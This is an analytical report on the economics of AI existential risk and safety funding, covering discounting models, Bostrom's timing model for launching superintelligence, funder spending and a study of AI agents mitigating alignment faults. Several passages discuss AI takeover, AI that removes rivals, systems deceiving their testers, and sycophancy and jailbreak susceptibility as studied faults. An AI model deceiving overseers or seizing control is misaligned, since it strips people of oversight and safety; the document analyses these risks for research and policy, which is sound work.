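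Lowering the risk in every future century also helps less than one might expect. If the risk is 20% per century, permanently cutting it by a tenth gains five-ninths of *v*, and permanently cutting it by nine-tenths gains 45*v*.

### If the danger passes

Safety work becomes much more valuable if the risk will soon fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan thought humanity was living through a "time of perils", in which technology had given people the power to destroy themselves before they had learned to manage that power. He thought they could be much safer if they survived this period.

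Suppose the risk is 10% this century and 0.1% in every later one. Survivors get *v* for this century and can expect 0.999/0.001 × *v*, or 999*v*, afterwards. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth still adds one percentage point to the chance of survival, but survival is now worth 1,000*v*, so the gain rises from 0.1*v* to 10*v*.

If the danger lasts for *N* centuries and the risk then falls to *r*ₗ, the gain is

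*fv* × [1 − (1 − *r*)ᴺ] + *f* × *r* × (1 − *r*)ᴺ⁻¹ × *v*(1 − *r*ₗ)/*r*ₗ

The part before the plus sign is the gain while the danger lasts, and the part after it is the gain from the safer centuries. The table applies the formula to a 10% risk that safety work cuts by a tenth for this century only.

| Later risk per century | Danger lasts 1 century | Danger lasts 10 centuries | Danger lasts 50 centuries |
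|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (it never falls) | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 1% | 1*v* | 0.4*v* | 0.1*v* |
| 0.1% | 10*v* | 3.9*v* | 0.2*v* |
| 0.01% | 100*v* | 38.8*v* | 0.7*v* |

The gain is large only if the danger passes soon and the risk afterwards is very low. Thorstad compares this to a person with a 20% chance of dying each day. If the danger lasts only a weekend, it makes sense to spend heavily on staying alive. If it lasts a year, the person will almost certainly die anyway and would do better to enjoy the time left.

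Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser and acquire virtues such as patience, prudence and unity. Thorstad finds this too vague to support such a large fall in risk. He argues that even perfect unity would have a limited effect. If a country with 5% of the world's population came to care about everyone, it would have twenty times as many people to protect. Safety might then become twenty times as important to it, but that increase is still far too small to produce the fall in risk.

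Leopold Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that richer societies will spend more on safety, because they value extra consumption less and have more to lose. In his model, the risk rises for a time and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but he points out that consumption drives the risk in the model, while most people who expect a catastrophe worry about new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device that deflects asteroids away from Earth could send them towards it. And Aschenbrenner assumes that societies spend the right amount, although each country would prefer to let others pay.

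Space colonies would protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but such natural risks are a small part of the total. Ord puts the natural existential risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century and the total at one in six. An AI that had taken control of the Earth could probably overpower a few colonists on Mars. Settlements many light years apart would be safer, but they probably won't exist for millennia.

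Thorstad mentions in a footnote that AI could end the time of perils, for instance by putting civilisation under a single authority able to manage every other danger. He leaves that argument aside, though it may be the most important one for a decision about AI safety. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that humanity faces the risk from superintelligence only once. If superintelligence proves impossible, or if people survive its arrival, that risk is over. A benevolent superintelligence might then remove the other risks for good.

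Even if AI is a single trial, that alone does not produce a large gain. If other dangers kept the risk at 3% per century, cutting this century's 10% risk by a tenth would gain only about 0.33*v*. Most of the hundredfold increase in the earlier example requires an AI that also permanently suppresses pandemics, wars and rival AI systems. Developers might also keep building new superintelligent systems, each of which could go wrong.

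Even a small chance that the risk will fall can greatly increase the expected gain. If a funder gives a 10% chance to the risk dropping to 0.1% after this century, and otherwise expects it to stay at 10%, the expected gain is 0.9 × 0.1*v* + 0.1 × 10*v*, or 1.09*v*, almost eleven times the gain with constant risk. A one-in-a-million chance that surviving this century means lasting another billion years adds 0.1*v*, as much as the entire gain in the simple model. Greaves and MacAskill cite a scenario with 10⁴⁵ digital minds spread across the Milky Way. A one-in-a-million chance of that future would add about 10²⁷*v*, so the result would depend almost entirely on a scenario that the funder considers nearly impossible.

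### Tiny probabilities of enormous value

Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it ranks any guaranteed benefit, however large, below a tiny chance of something sufficiently good. In Thornley's example, $1 billion could be spent on AI alignment, for a 1-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, or on malaria nets, which would save 250,000 lives.

The next table shows how many lives the alignment work would save in expectation if the catastrophe were extinction. Its last column uses the much smaller effect that Jones's baseline curve implies for $1 billion of spending.

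| What preventing extinction saves | If the chance is 1 in 100,000 | If the chance is 1 in 9 million |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today (8.2 billion) | 82,000 | About 900 |
| 100 billion lives (constant 10% risk per century) | 1 million | About 11,000 |
| 10²⁴ lives | 10¹⁹ | About 10¹⁷ |

If alignment work has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing extinction, it beats the nets as long as preventing extinction saves more than 25 billion lives. That is about three times the present population, so a funder who cares about the next two centuries can justify the spending without assuming that humanity will settle space. If the chance is 1 in 9 million, the funder has to count the vast number of people who might live in the far future. The charge of fanaticism is therefore serious for programmes with very small effects on the risk, or for a funder who thinks such a vast future is very unlikely.

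One of the two replies Thornley reports is that the probabilities may not be small enough to cause a problem. People fasten their seat belts on journeys where the chance of a fatal crash is far below 1 in 100,000. This reply works for the chance that research prevents a catastrophe, but not for a one-in-a-million guess about galactic civilisations.

The other reply is that rejecting fanaticism also has strange results. Nicholas Beckstead and Teruji Thomas ask what happens when someone moves from a safe bet to a risky one in small steps. Suppose you can save a million lives for certain, and each step multiplies the number of lives by ten while reducing the probability by 1% of its current value. Each step looks like a great improvement, but after about 1,375 steps the probability is one in a million. Anyone who prefers the original certainty must either refuse a step, turning down ten times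 as many lives because of a barely noticeable fall in probability, or accept that a series of improvements can end in something worse. This shows that fanaticism is hard to avoid, but not that it is right.

### The dismal theorem

The economist Martin Weitzman found a similar problem in climate policy. In his "dismal theorem" of 2009, he showed that under certain assumptions, there is no limit to how much people today should give up to provide one more unit of consumption in the future.

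The theorem depends on how quickly disasters become less likely as they get worse. Suppose an extra dollar is worth 100 times as much to people who have lost 90% of their consumption, 10,000 times as much to people who have lost 99%, and a million times as much to people who have lost 99.9%.

| Consumption falls to | Value of an extra dollar | Probability falling slowly | Probability × value | Probability falling quickly | Probability × value |
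|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth | 100 | 1% | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| A hundredth | 10,000 | 0.1% | 10 | 0.001% | 0.1 |
| A thousandth | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 0.000001% | 0.01 |

The products add up to little more than 1 when the probabilities fall quickly. But when the probabilities fall slowly, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail, each worse disaster adds more than the one before, and the total grows without limit. Weitzman thought climate risk has a fat tail because people have too little data on extreme warming to rule out the worst cases.

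William Nordhaus, another climate economist, replied that a fat tail makes the total infinite only if the value of an extra dollar also keeps growing without limit as consumption approaches zero. That would mean society should pay any amount to remove an infinitesimal chance of losing all consumption, and nobody behaves that way. Weitzman accepted the need for a limit but stressed that the total depends heavily on where it is set. In the table, the total is 11 if we ignore everything worse than a fall to a hundredth, and 111 if we include the fall to a thousandth.

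Jones's calculation avoids the dismal theorem because it puts a finite value on each life. The longtermist calculation can have the same problem the theorem describes, because the number of possible lives can grow faster than the probability of the scenario falls. A settled Milky Way with digital minds allows 10¹⁵ times as many lives as a settled solar system with digital minds, so the galactic scenario contributes more to the total unless it is at least 10¹⁵ times less likely.

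### Limits on value and discounts for time

One way to stop the largest scenario from dominating is to set a limit on how good a future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), an essay from Forethought, discusses a version in which total value rises with total wellbeing but levels off. The essay describes a "common-sense utopia" of 100 billion people with wonderful lives, no war and very little suffering. Few people would exchange it for a 99.9% chance of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of an even better future. If refusing is right, no future is worth more than 1,000 times as much as that utopia.

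A limit like this prevents a small enough chance of a wonderful future from outweighing every certain benefit. But it also makes extra lives count for less and less in a civilisation already near the limit. A billion more people with excellent lives might add almost nothing, although each life would be as good for the person living it as any other. Extinction would still be a great loss, since it would rule out the utopia.

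Discounting later benefits reduces the total more drastically. Thorstad separates two reasons for discounting. One is that humanity may not survive to enjoy future benefits. The other is that some people think benefits matter less simply because they come later, which economists call pure time preference. A 10% risk of extinction per century justifies discounting by only about 0.1% a year. But if 10 billion people live in every future century, a pure time preference of 1% a year makes all of them together count for about as much as 10 billion people now. At that rate, even 10³⁸ lives that begin 10,000 years from now count for less than one life today.

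Many philosophers reject pure time preference because a person's suffering is just as real if it happens later. At a discount rate of 1% a year, one death today would matter more than a million deaths in 1,400 years. Sceptics of longtermism can use Thorstad's model to discount the future without that implication, but only if the risk stays high.

### Why an AI takeover may differ from extinction

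The sixth premise is much less secure for an AI takeover than for a pandemic, because the AI systems could build a vast civilisation afterwards. In 2003 Bostrom defined existential risk by the fate of "Earth-originating intelligent life", which could include AI. Greaves and MacAskill count as "human" any descendants with a moral status at least comparable to ours, even if they are not biological. An AI civilisation might therefore contain many of the future lives they count.

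The loss still depends on how much better the human-run future would have been than the AI-run one. Suppose the human-run future is worth 10²⁴ good lives. If the AI-run future is worth nothing, a takeover loses 10²⁴. If it is worth 90% as much, the takeover still loses 10²³, which is about 12 trillion times the number of people alive today. A tenfold change in severity therefore hardly affects the comparison with malaria nets. But if the AI-run future is worth more than the human-run one, the size of the future becomes a reason not to prevent the takeover for anyone who accepts all the other premises.

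These differences matter much more when a funder compares ways of improving the long-term future. *Beyond Existential Risk* imagines a strong world government that would reduce a 1% risk of extinction from bioweapons to zero, but would also make the future 5% less valuable by locking in authoritarian control. Compared with a free future that is certain to avoid extinction, the expected value is 99% without the government and 95% with it. Under Maxipok, the government is still the better choice, because the rule doesn't count differences in value between futures that avoid catastrophe. A funder could make the same mistake when judging an AI safety policy that prevents takeover by concentrating power.

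Thorstad's assumption about later risk also affects the comparison. If people remain in control and the risk stays at 10% per century, survival is worth 10*v*. A single AI system that had removed its rivals might reduce the risk to 0.1% per century, in which case its civilisation would last 100 times as long on average. That civilisation would match the value of the human-run future even if each century were worth only 1% as much. But if an aligned AI could make a human-run civilisation equally safe, that future would be worth 1,000*v*, and the AI-run civilisation would not be expected to last any longer.

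## Weighing severe harm against the benefits of advanced AI

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If advanced AI could cure the diseases that kill most of them, postponing it to make it safer would also lead to deaths.

Cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 82 million expected lives, as many as die from all causes in about 16 months. So even if AI could prevent every death, delaying it by a year would be worthwhile if that lowered the risk by more than about 0.76 points. If the catastrophe would kill only half of humanity, a one-point cut would justify about eight months of delay.

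### The risk at which launching shortens life

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) counts only people alive today and reaches a very different result from his 2003 argument for accepting very long delays. He compares building superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease.

In Bostrom's simplest model, the choice is between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left, since global life expectancy is about 73 and the median age is a little over 30. Bostrom supposes that a successful launch would lead to medicine that keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. Life expectancy would then be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years.

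If launching kills everyone immediately with probability *x*, it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

***x* < 1 − 40/1,400 = 97.1%**

If success raised life expectancy only to 60 years, the cut-off would be 1 − 40/60, or 33.3%. Both figures would be higher if success also improved people's lives.

| Life expectancy after success | Life as good as now | Twice as good | Ten times as good |
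|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

The model also covers catastrophes that leave survivors. Bostrom notes that *x* can stand for the expected share of people who die, so a takeover that kills half of humanity counts as 50%. He adds that even a 100% chance of misaligned superintelligence might be tolerable, because some people might survive it. But the risk would be tolerable only if the survivors also received the medicine. If a takeover were certain, killed half of humanity and left everyone else with their usual 40 years, average remaining life expectancy would fall to 20 years.

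The cut-off is also much lower if the bad outcome is worse than death. Suppose failure meant 1,400 years of misery as intense as the happiness that success would bring. Launching would then be worthwhile only if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 − *x* × 1,400 is more than 40, which requires a risk below 48.6%.

### What the simple model leaves out

Bostrom says his analysis does not by itself support any policy. It leaves out future generations and what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as the moral status of digital minds and trade between superintelligences. The simple model also ignores differences between people. Someone who is old, sick or poor has less to lose from a failed launch and less time to wait, so an early launch suits them better than it suits a healthy young person.

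In the model, 1,400 years of life are 35 times as valuable as 40, but few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately. Many also care less about benefits that are centuries away. If people discount the future at 3% a year, 40 years of life expectancy is worth about 18 years now and 1,400 years is worth about 33. The cut-off then falls from 97% to about 44%. If life after success is also twice as good, the cut-off rises to about 72%.

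### When waiting pays

Developers could also wait while researchers make the system safer. Write *p* for the risk of launching now, *d* for the amount by which a year's wait lowers that risk, and *m* for the share of people who die of other causes during the year. The chance that someone alive today lives to see a successful launch is

launching now: 1 − *p*

launching in a year: (1 − *m*) × (1 − *p* + *d*)

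The lower line is larger, to a close approximation, when

***d* / (1 − *p*) > *m***

Delaying launch is worthwhile only if the yearly fall in risk, divided by the chance of success, exceeds yearly mortality. The chance of success matters because the people who die during the wait would have benefited from an immediate launch only if it had succeeded.

If the risk from launching is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting a year lowers it by 2 percentage points. That raises the chance of a successful launch from 80% to 82%, a relative increase of 2.5%. A life expectancy of 40 years corresponds to a constant mortality of 1/40, or 2.5% a year, so waiting a year and launching now are equally good. Either way, the expected number of people who live to see a successful launch is about 6.56 billion of the 8.2 billion alive today.

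If the risk of catastrophe were 50%, waiting a year would lower it by 5 points. Dividing those 5 points by the 50% chance of avoiding catastrophe gives 10%, so people should wait. At 10% risk, the same calculation gives only 1.1%, so they should launch. The severity of the catastrophe can also determine whether to wait. Someone who expects it to kill everyone is indifferent between launching and waiting at a 20% risk. Someone who expects it to kill half of humanity, and the rest to benefit fully, should treat that 20% as a 10% risk and launch immediately.

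Bostrom's full formula also counts the years people live while they wait, and it lets the risk fall continuously. With this formula, the break-even risk in this example is 18.6%, so the best wait is 8.1 months if the risk starts at 20%. The table shows the best wait for other cases.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of its current level | None | None | 14.3 years |
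| 10% | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Very slow progress makes waiting pointless unless the risk is extremely high, and very fast progress makes a long wait unnecessary. The best wait also depends on other assumptions. In one case, discounting at 3% a year lengthens it from 8.1 months to 2.6 years. If life after success is also twice as good, the best choice is to launch immediately.

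The 2.5% mortality rate overstates the harm of short delays. The 62 million people who die each year are about 0.76% of the population. A constant 2.5% gives the right average life expectancy, but it moves many deaths from later decades into the next few years. At 0.76%, waiting a year in the break-even case would let about 6.67 billion people see a successful launch, instead of 6.56 billion. The best wait would then probably be several years rather than eight months.

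### Why the timing of a pause matters

Bostrom expects a burst of progress in AI safety once developers have built superintelligence but not yet released it, followed by diminishing returns. Researchers can study only weaker systems until then, but at that point they could test the actual system and use it to help with their work.

In one of Bostrom's scenarios, the system is ready now and the risk falls by 70% a year for about four months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that. If the initial risk is 20%, the best pause is 1.3 years, which covers the two periods when risk falls fastest. The best pause is 3.6 months if the initial risk is 5%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%. Bostrom summarises his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should reach the capability quickly and then be ready to slow down before full release.

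The advice to hurry depends heavily on a burst of progress in safety research once a superintelligence exists. Nobody has measured how fast that progress would be, because nobody has had a superintelligence to study. A system that could deceive its testers might make safety work harder, and early research would then be worth more than Bostrom assumes.

He also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its risk, so a system with a 20% risk fails one test in five. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 20.2% to 17.3%. In another, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. If developers are willing to act on the results, people are better off in both scenarios, because developers can release a system that keeps passing and hold back one that keeps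 failing.

Bostrom worries that a badly organised pause could push development towards less careful developers or secret military projects, or become a permanent ban. Faster computers could also accumulate during the pause and make progress more sudden when it ended. He is more favourable to a leading company pausing to take extra precautions while it is ahead, since that pause would end automatically when a competitor caught up. But he estimates that current leads last only a few months, much shorter than most of the waits in the table.

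### Extra wealth and extra years of life

Most of the benefit in Bostrom's model comes from longer lives. People should accept much less risk if AI mainly makes them richer. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how long society should run an AI that speeds up economic growth but might cause extinction. In the main example of his 2023 working paper, consumption grows by 10% a year while the AI runs, and each year carries a 1% risk of extinction, a figure Jones made up for illustration. When society shuts the AI down, people keep the level of consumption they have reached.

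Running the AI for longer is worthwhile as long as

**growth rate / yearly risk > value of a year of life**

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of yearly consumption. Jones puts it at about $250,000 in the United States, roughly six times average consumption. The left side is 10%/1%, or 10, so society should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten times their consumption. How long that takes depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal.

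| How satisfaction rises with consumption | Years the AI runs | Consumption at the end | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic: each doubling adds the same amount | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| Diminishing faster (γ = 2) | 4.5 | 1.57 times | 4% |
| Diminishing faster still (γ = 3) | 2.4 | 1.27 times | 2% |

Here γ measures how fast the benefit of extra consumption diminishes, and it equals 1 in the logarithmic case. If the risk is 2% a year instead of 1%, the left side is 5. That is less than 6, so society should never switch the AI on, whichever row is right.

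When γ is 2, satisfaction has a ceiling. On a scale where death is 0, the average American is at 6, and unlimited wealth would raise that only to 7. Even if living standards would otherwise never rise, unlimited wealth would justify a risk of death of at most one in seven, or about 14%.

This ceiling doesn't apply to longer life. Jones writes that lower mortality is "in the same units" as existential risk, because both change how long people live. Suppose AI doubled life expectancy from 100 years to 200 and changed nothing else. People who value every year equally would accept an extinction risk of up to 50%, and those who discount the future at 1% a year would accept up to 25%. Someone who thinks AI will bring great wealth but little medical progress should therefore be far more cautious than Bostrom's cut-offs suggest.

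In *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, Houlden (2024) adds a six-month pause to Jones's model. He assumes that the AI would raise growth to 30% a year, and that the pause lowers its yearly risk from 1% to either 0.95% or 0.9%. In the cases he tries, the pause is worthwhile only if the appeal of extra consumption fades fairly slowly and either people discount the future very little or the pause lowers the risk to 0.9%. Otherwise, the lost growth outweighs the gain in safety. Houlden warns against taking such results literally, but they show that even a short pause has to reduce the risk noticeably to be worthwhile.

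### Who gets to take the risk

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström wants a solid majority of the world's population to support building superintelligence before anyone does it. He doesn't require unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. He doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for the prospect of living to 1,000.

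Bostrom's disclaimer about policy doesn't satisfy Häggström, who calls the restriction to people alive today a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation that policymakers may still take from the paper. Bostrom told commenters with similar complaints that he would not endorse this perspective as the whole truth. He thinks it could be part of a more plausible view, and that philosophers can usefully work out the implications of each part separately.

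Häggström's demand for consent is reasonable because nobody can opt out of the risk. But a vote would not treat everyone's interests equally either, since a healthy majority could choose a twenty-year delay that a dying minority would reject.

### The value of humanity continuing

Several commenters objected that people want more than long lives for themselves. They want their children to have good lives, and many want humanity to continue after they die. Bostrom answers that concern for relatives may lead grandparents to favour delaying advanced AI for the sake of their grandchildren, but may also lead younger people to want to hurry for the sake of their parents. He points out that governments spend much less on distant generations than on their current citizens.

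One commenter replied that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity dies out. This seems right, and even a modest concern for the future can change Bostrom's results considerably. Another commenter suggested assuming that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In the case where the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, they could wait almost 11 years instead of eight months, which would reduce the risk at launch from 18.6% to about 6%.

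### Doubts about the medicine

The 1,400-year figure is based on two assumptions, that a superintelligence would defeat ageing and that everyone would receive the treatment. Commenters doubted both, especially if a small group controlled the AI. If ageing proves much harder to treat, as in Bostrom's own 60-year example, the cut-off drops to 33%.

Uncertainty about the medicine changes the cut-off less than one might expect. If there is a 10% chance that success means 1,400 years and a 90% chance that it means 60, the average is 194 years and the cut-off is still 79%. But most of that average comes from the 10% case. A funder who distrusts small probabilities of enormous benefits when they support safety spending should distrust them equally here.

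Some critics also thought Bostrom paid too little attention to other ways of extending life. Less powerful AI could speed up medical research without the same danger, and some people hope that doctors will one day revive frozen patients. Bostrom agrees that progress of either kind would justify a longer wait, but notes that anti-ageing research has been slow so far and very few people choose to be frozen. In the scenario where the system is ready now and the initial risk is 50%, the best pause rises from 1.3 years to 6.3 when he assumes that mortality falls to the 1,400-year level before launch.

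### What this means for safety research

Safety research can lower the risk without delaying the launch of advanced AI. In the break-even case, a year's delay reduces the risk from 20% to 18%, but the deaths during that year cancel out the gain. If extra research achieved the same reduction by the original launch date, the expected number of people who see a successful launch would rise from 6.56 billion to about 6.72 billion, a gain of 164 million. If a catastrophe would kill only half of humanity, the gain would be 82 million. Someone who accepts all of Bostrom's assumptions and opposes a pause therefore still has a strong reason to fund research.

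Research can also make waiting more productive. The next table shows the chance, under Bostrom's formula, that a person alive today lives to see a successful launch if developers launch at the best time for each rate of progress.

| Yearly fall in risk | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 50% |
| 10% | 80% | 64% |
| 50% | 91% | 88% |
| 90% | 96% | 95% |

If the risk is 50% now, increasing its yearly fall from 10% to 50% raises this chance by 24 percentage points and shortens the best wait from 9.4 years to 3.9. If the risk is 20% now, the same change raises the chance by 11 points but lengthens the best wait from eight months to 2.6 years, because each year of waiting reduces the risk more.

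More money won't always speed up the work. Some experiments take time however many people work on them, and some may have to wait until the finished system exists. That work may still require a pause, but a pause without any research would only postpone the same risk.

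## What safety research can achieve and which work each view favours

Economists and philosophers have had to assume how much safety research lowers the risk of a catastrophe. The best evidence so far concerns faults researchers can already test for, such as deceiving or flattering users. Donors expect to give about three times as much to AI safety in 2026 as in 2025, so each additional dollar may achieve less.

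### Scale, tractability and neglectedness

Funders often compare problems by their scale, tractability and neglectedness. Scale is how much good it would do to remove the problem, which depends on its severity and probability. Tractability is how far extra work would reduce the problem, and neglectedness is how little money and effort already go to it. Neglectedness matters because early funders tend to pick the most promising projects and leave weaker ones for later funders.

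In suitable units, the three multiply:

**good per extra dollar = good from removing 1% of the problem × percentage of the problem that 1% more money removes × percentage by which one dollar increases the money**

The table compares two problems with invented numbers.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 100 million | 1 million |
| Current spending | $2 billion | $10 million |
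| Cost of 1% more funding | $20 million | $100,000 |
| Share of the problem this removes | 0.01% | 0.05% |
| Expected lives saved | 10,000 | 500 |
| Cost per expected life | $2,000 | $200 |

Problem A is a hundred times as large, but the next dollar does ten times as much good if it goes to Problem B.

Sometimes a shortage of staff, rather than money, limits what a funder can achieve. Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, says in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that staff time is the main limit on its impact. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a recruitment post for its AI teams, estimates that a new grantmaker would probably direct over $30 million in the first year, and that without one the money would usually go unspent. If so, another $30 million would do little until Coefficient had hired someone to spend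 it well.

Returns also fall as budgets grow. GiveWell, which looks for the most cost-effective charities in global health, funds programmes that are at least a certain number of times as cost-effective as a fixed benchmark. In *Scaling Our Impact, With Support From a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026), it reports lowering this threshold from 8 times the benchmark to 6 because it expected more money. A grant that just meets the new threshold does a quarter less good per dollar than one that just met the old threshold.

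### Who pays for safety research now

| Funder | Period | Amount | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 2024 | $168 million | Commitments to technical AI safety, security and building up the field |
| Coefficient Giving | 2025 | $351 million | The same |
| Coefficient Giving | 2026, projected | Over $1 billion | The same |
| 13 philanthropic funders together | 2025 | About $566 million | Grants, partly estimated, with some overlap |
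| 13 philanthropic funders together | 2026, expected | About $1.85 billion | Plans, targets and estimates, with some overlap |
| The Alignment Project (UK) | Whole fund | Over £27 million | Government, company and charitable money for outside researchers |

The totals for 13 funders are sums of the figures in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. They include Coefficient, so adding the rows together would count Coefficient twice. Manifund warns that its figures also count some money twice, for example when one funder gives through another.

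Several of the 2026 figures are also uncertain. The $200 million for the donor adviser Longview Philanthropy was a target on a web page that Longview has since removed. The $100 million for the Swiss funder Macroscopic is the most it plans to give across all its interests, which include animal welfare. Coefficient's figures are firmer, but they include training programmes for newcomers as well as research. Coefficient also counts multi-year grants in the year it commits them, including a three-year, $68 million grant to Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress.

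The OpenAI Foundation, which owns about a quarter of OpenAI, is the funder whose safety spending is hardest to estimate. Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026) reports that the Foundation plans to invest at least $1 billion this year, but that sum also covers medical research, jobs and community programmes. Manifund estimates $250 million for safety. By November the Foundation had not published a list of its safety grants.

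Government spending is more scattered. *A genealogy of AI safety* finds that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, through bodies in the UK, Canada, Australia and the European Union. Philanthropy has grown so fast since then that the order may have reversed. The UK's AI Security Institute runs the Alignment Project, which Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* describes as one of the largest pools of money for independent safety research, though companies provide part of its money. Nvidia has separately promised British researchers computing power that it values at $250 million over five years.

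The largest unknown is how much the AI laboratories spend on safety research. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan notes that, according to one leading laboratory's accounts, at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. That share combines safety research with work to make models more capable. OpenAI pledged in 2023 to use 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to align superintelligence, over four years, but the pledge doesn't show how much it actually used. Some safety research also improves products, so even a laboratory that wanted to publish a safety budget would have to decide what to include.

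Older estimates of total spending can mislead. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) put global spending in 2024 at just over $100 million, but Coefficient alone committed more than that.

Much more money may follow. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) predicts that the stock-market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI will create the world's largest charitable organisations. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) estimates that $40 billion a year in funding depends on the two listings. Coefficient also expects philanthropic funding to grow, but says the amount and timing are unclear. It is spending faster now partly so that research organisations can hire and expand before the money arrives.

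Anthropic had listed its shares by late November. Austin Chen (2026), Manifund's founder, points out in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* that this leaves safety research exposed to a fall in the value of AI companies. He suspects that even donors outside the laboratories hold much of their wealth in AI. One person he consulted replied that this exposure may not matter much, because safety funding would be less valuable if AI had stalled.

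### What an expected life costs

Suppose $1 billion of research lowers the risk of a disaster by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000. If the disaster would kill all 8.2 billion people, the research saves 820,000 expected lives at about $1,200 each. The cost per expected life saved rises to about $2,400 if the disaster would kill half of humanity, and to about $122,000 if it would kill 1%.

GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) estimates that its four leading programmes save a life for between $3,500 (vitamin A supplements) and $5,500 (malaria nets). On these numbers, safety research is about three to four and a half times as cost-effective as the charities if the disaster would kill everyone, and still somewhat more cost-effective if it would kill half of humanity. If it would kill 1%, the research is 22 to 35 times less cost-effective. The break-even point is a disaster that would kill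 between 22% and 35% of humanity, depending on which programme is compared.

However, the 0.01 points is only an assumption, so the table also gives the cost for larger and smaller effects.

| How much $1 billion lowers the risk | Everyone would die | Half would die | 1% would die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percentage points | $122 | $244 | $12,200 |
| 0.01 points | $1,220 | $2,440 | $122,000 |
| 0.001 points | $12,200 | $24,400 | $1.2 million |
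| About 1 in 9 million (Jones's baseline curve) | $1.1 million | $2.2 million | $110 million |

Jones's rule of thumb is that 1% more spending cuts the risk by 0.01% of its current level. If there is a 1% chance that AI kills everyone, that is 82 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% cut would prevent 8,200 of them. Philanthropists expect to give $1.85 billion, and 1% more would cost $18.5 million, or about $2,300 per expected life saved. Jones's curve gives a figure nearly 500 times higher, because a few billion dollars is a negligible sum on the curve.

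By the same rule, a problem can quickly stop being neglected. At the 2025 spending level of $566 million, a 1% increase cost only $5.7 million, or about $700 per expected life saved. If laboratories spend as much on safety as philanthropists do, both figures should double.

GiveWell's estimates are based on far better evidence, including many high-quality studies of malaria medicine and nets. GiveWell directed $427 million to charities in 2025 and expects this to save about 86,000 lives, at roughly $5,000 per life (GiveWell, 2026). The real cost per life is somewhat lower, because some of the $427 million went to grants that were not aimed mainly at preventing deaths, and the 86,000 excludes any lives those grants save.

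A commenter on Impatient_Longtermist's post used such figures to argue against Jones, saying that paying up to $10 million to save a life looks wasteful if a charity can save one for $5,000. Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was addressing American policymakers, who mostly spend money on American lives. About 4% of people are American, so when a disaster would kill 1% of humanity, the billion-dollar programme costs about $3 million for each American life it saves, well below the government's limit of roughly $10 million. The programme can therefore be a good use of American taxes even if a donation would do more good elsewhere.

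### What automated researchers have achieved

AI systems can now do some safety research themselves. In August 2026, a study from Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley, tested how well AI agents could mitigate ten known faults in AI models (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*). The faults included deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users' mistaken beliefs) and giving in to "jailbreaks" (tricks for getting a model to help with something harmful).

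Five agents, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, worked on one fault at a time:

1. Each agent read earlier research and chose a training method.
2. It wrote a short paper describing the method before seeing any results, so that it couldn't invent a justification afterwards.
3. Another AI system checked the code for forbidden shortcuts, such as training on the test questions.
4. The agent trained a small model for about half an hour, and a separate program scored it on several tests.
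5. The agents shared their results and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

The score measures how much of the possible improvement a method achieves:

**(score after training − score before) / (perfect score − score before)**

If a model answers honestly 60% of the time and training raises this to 80%, the method has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues combined the scores so that an agent's method earned credit only if it improved the score on every test. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

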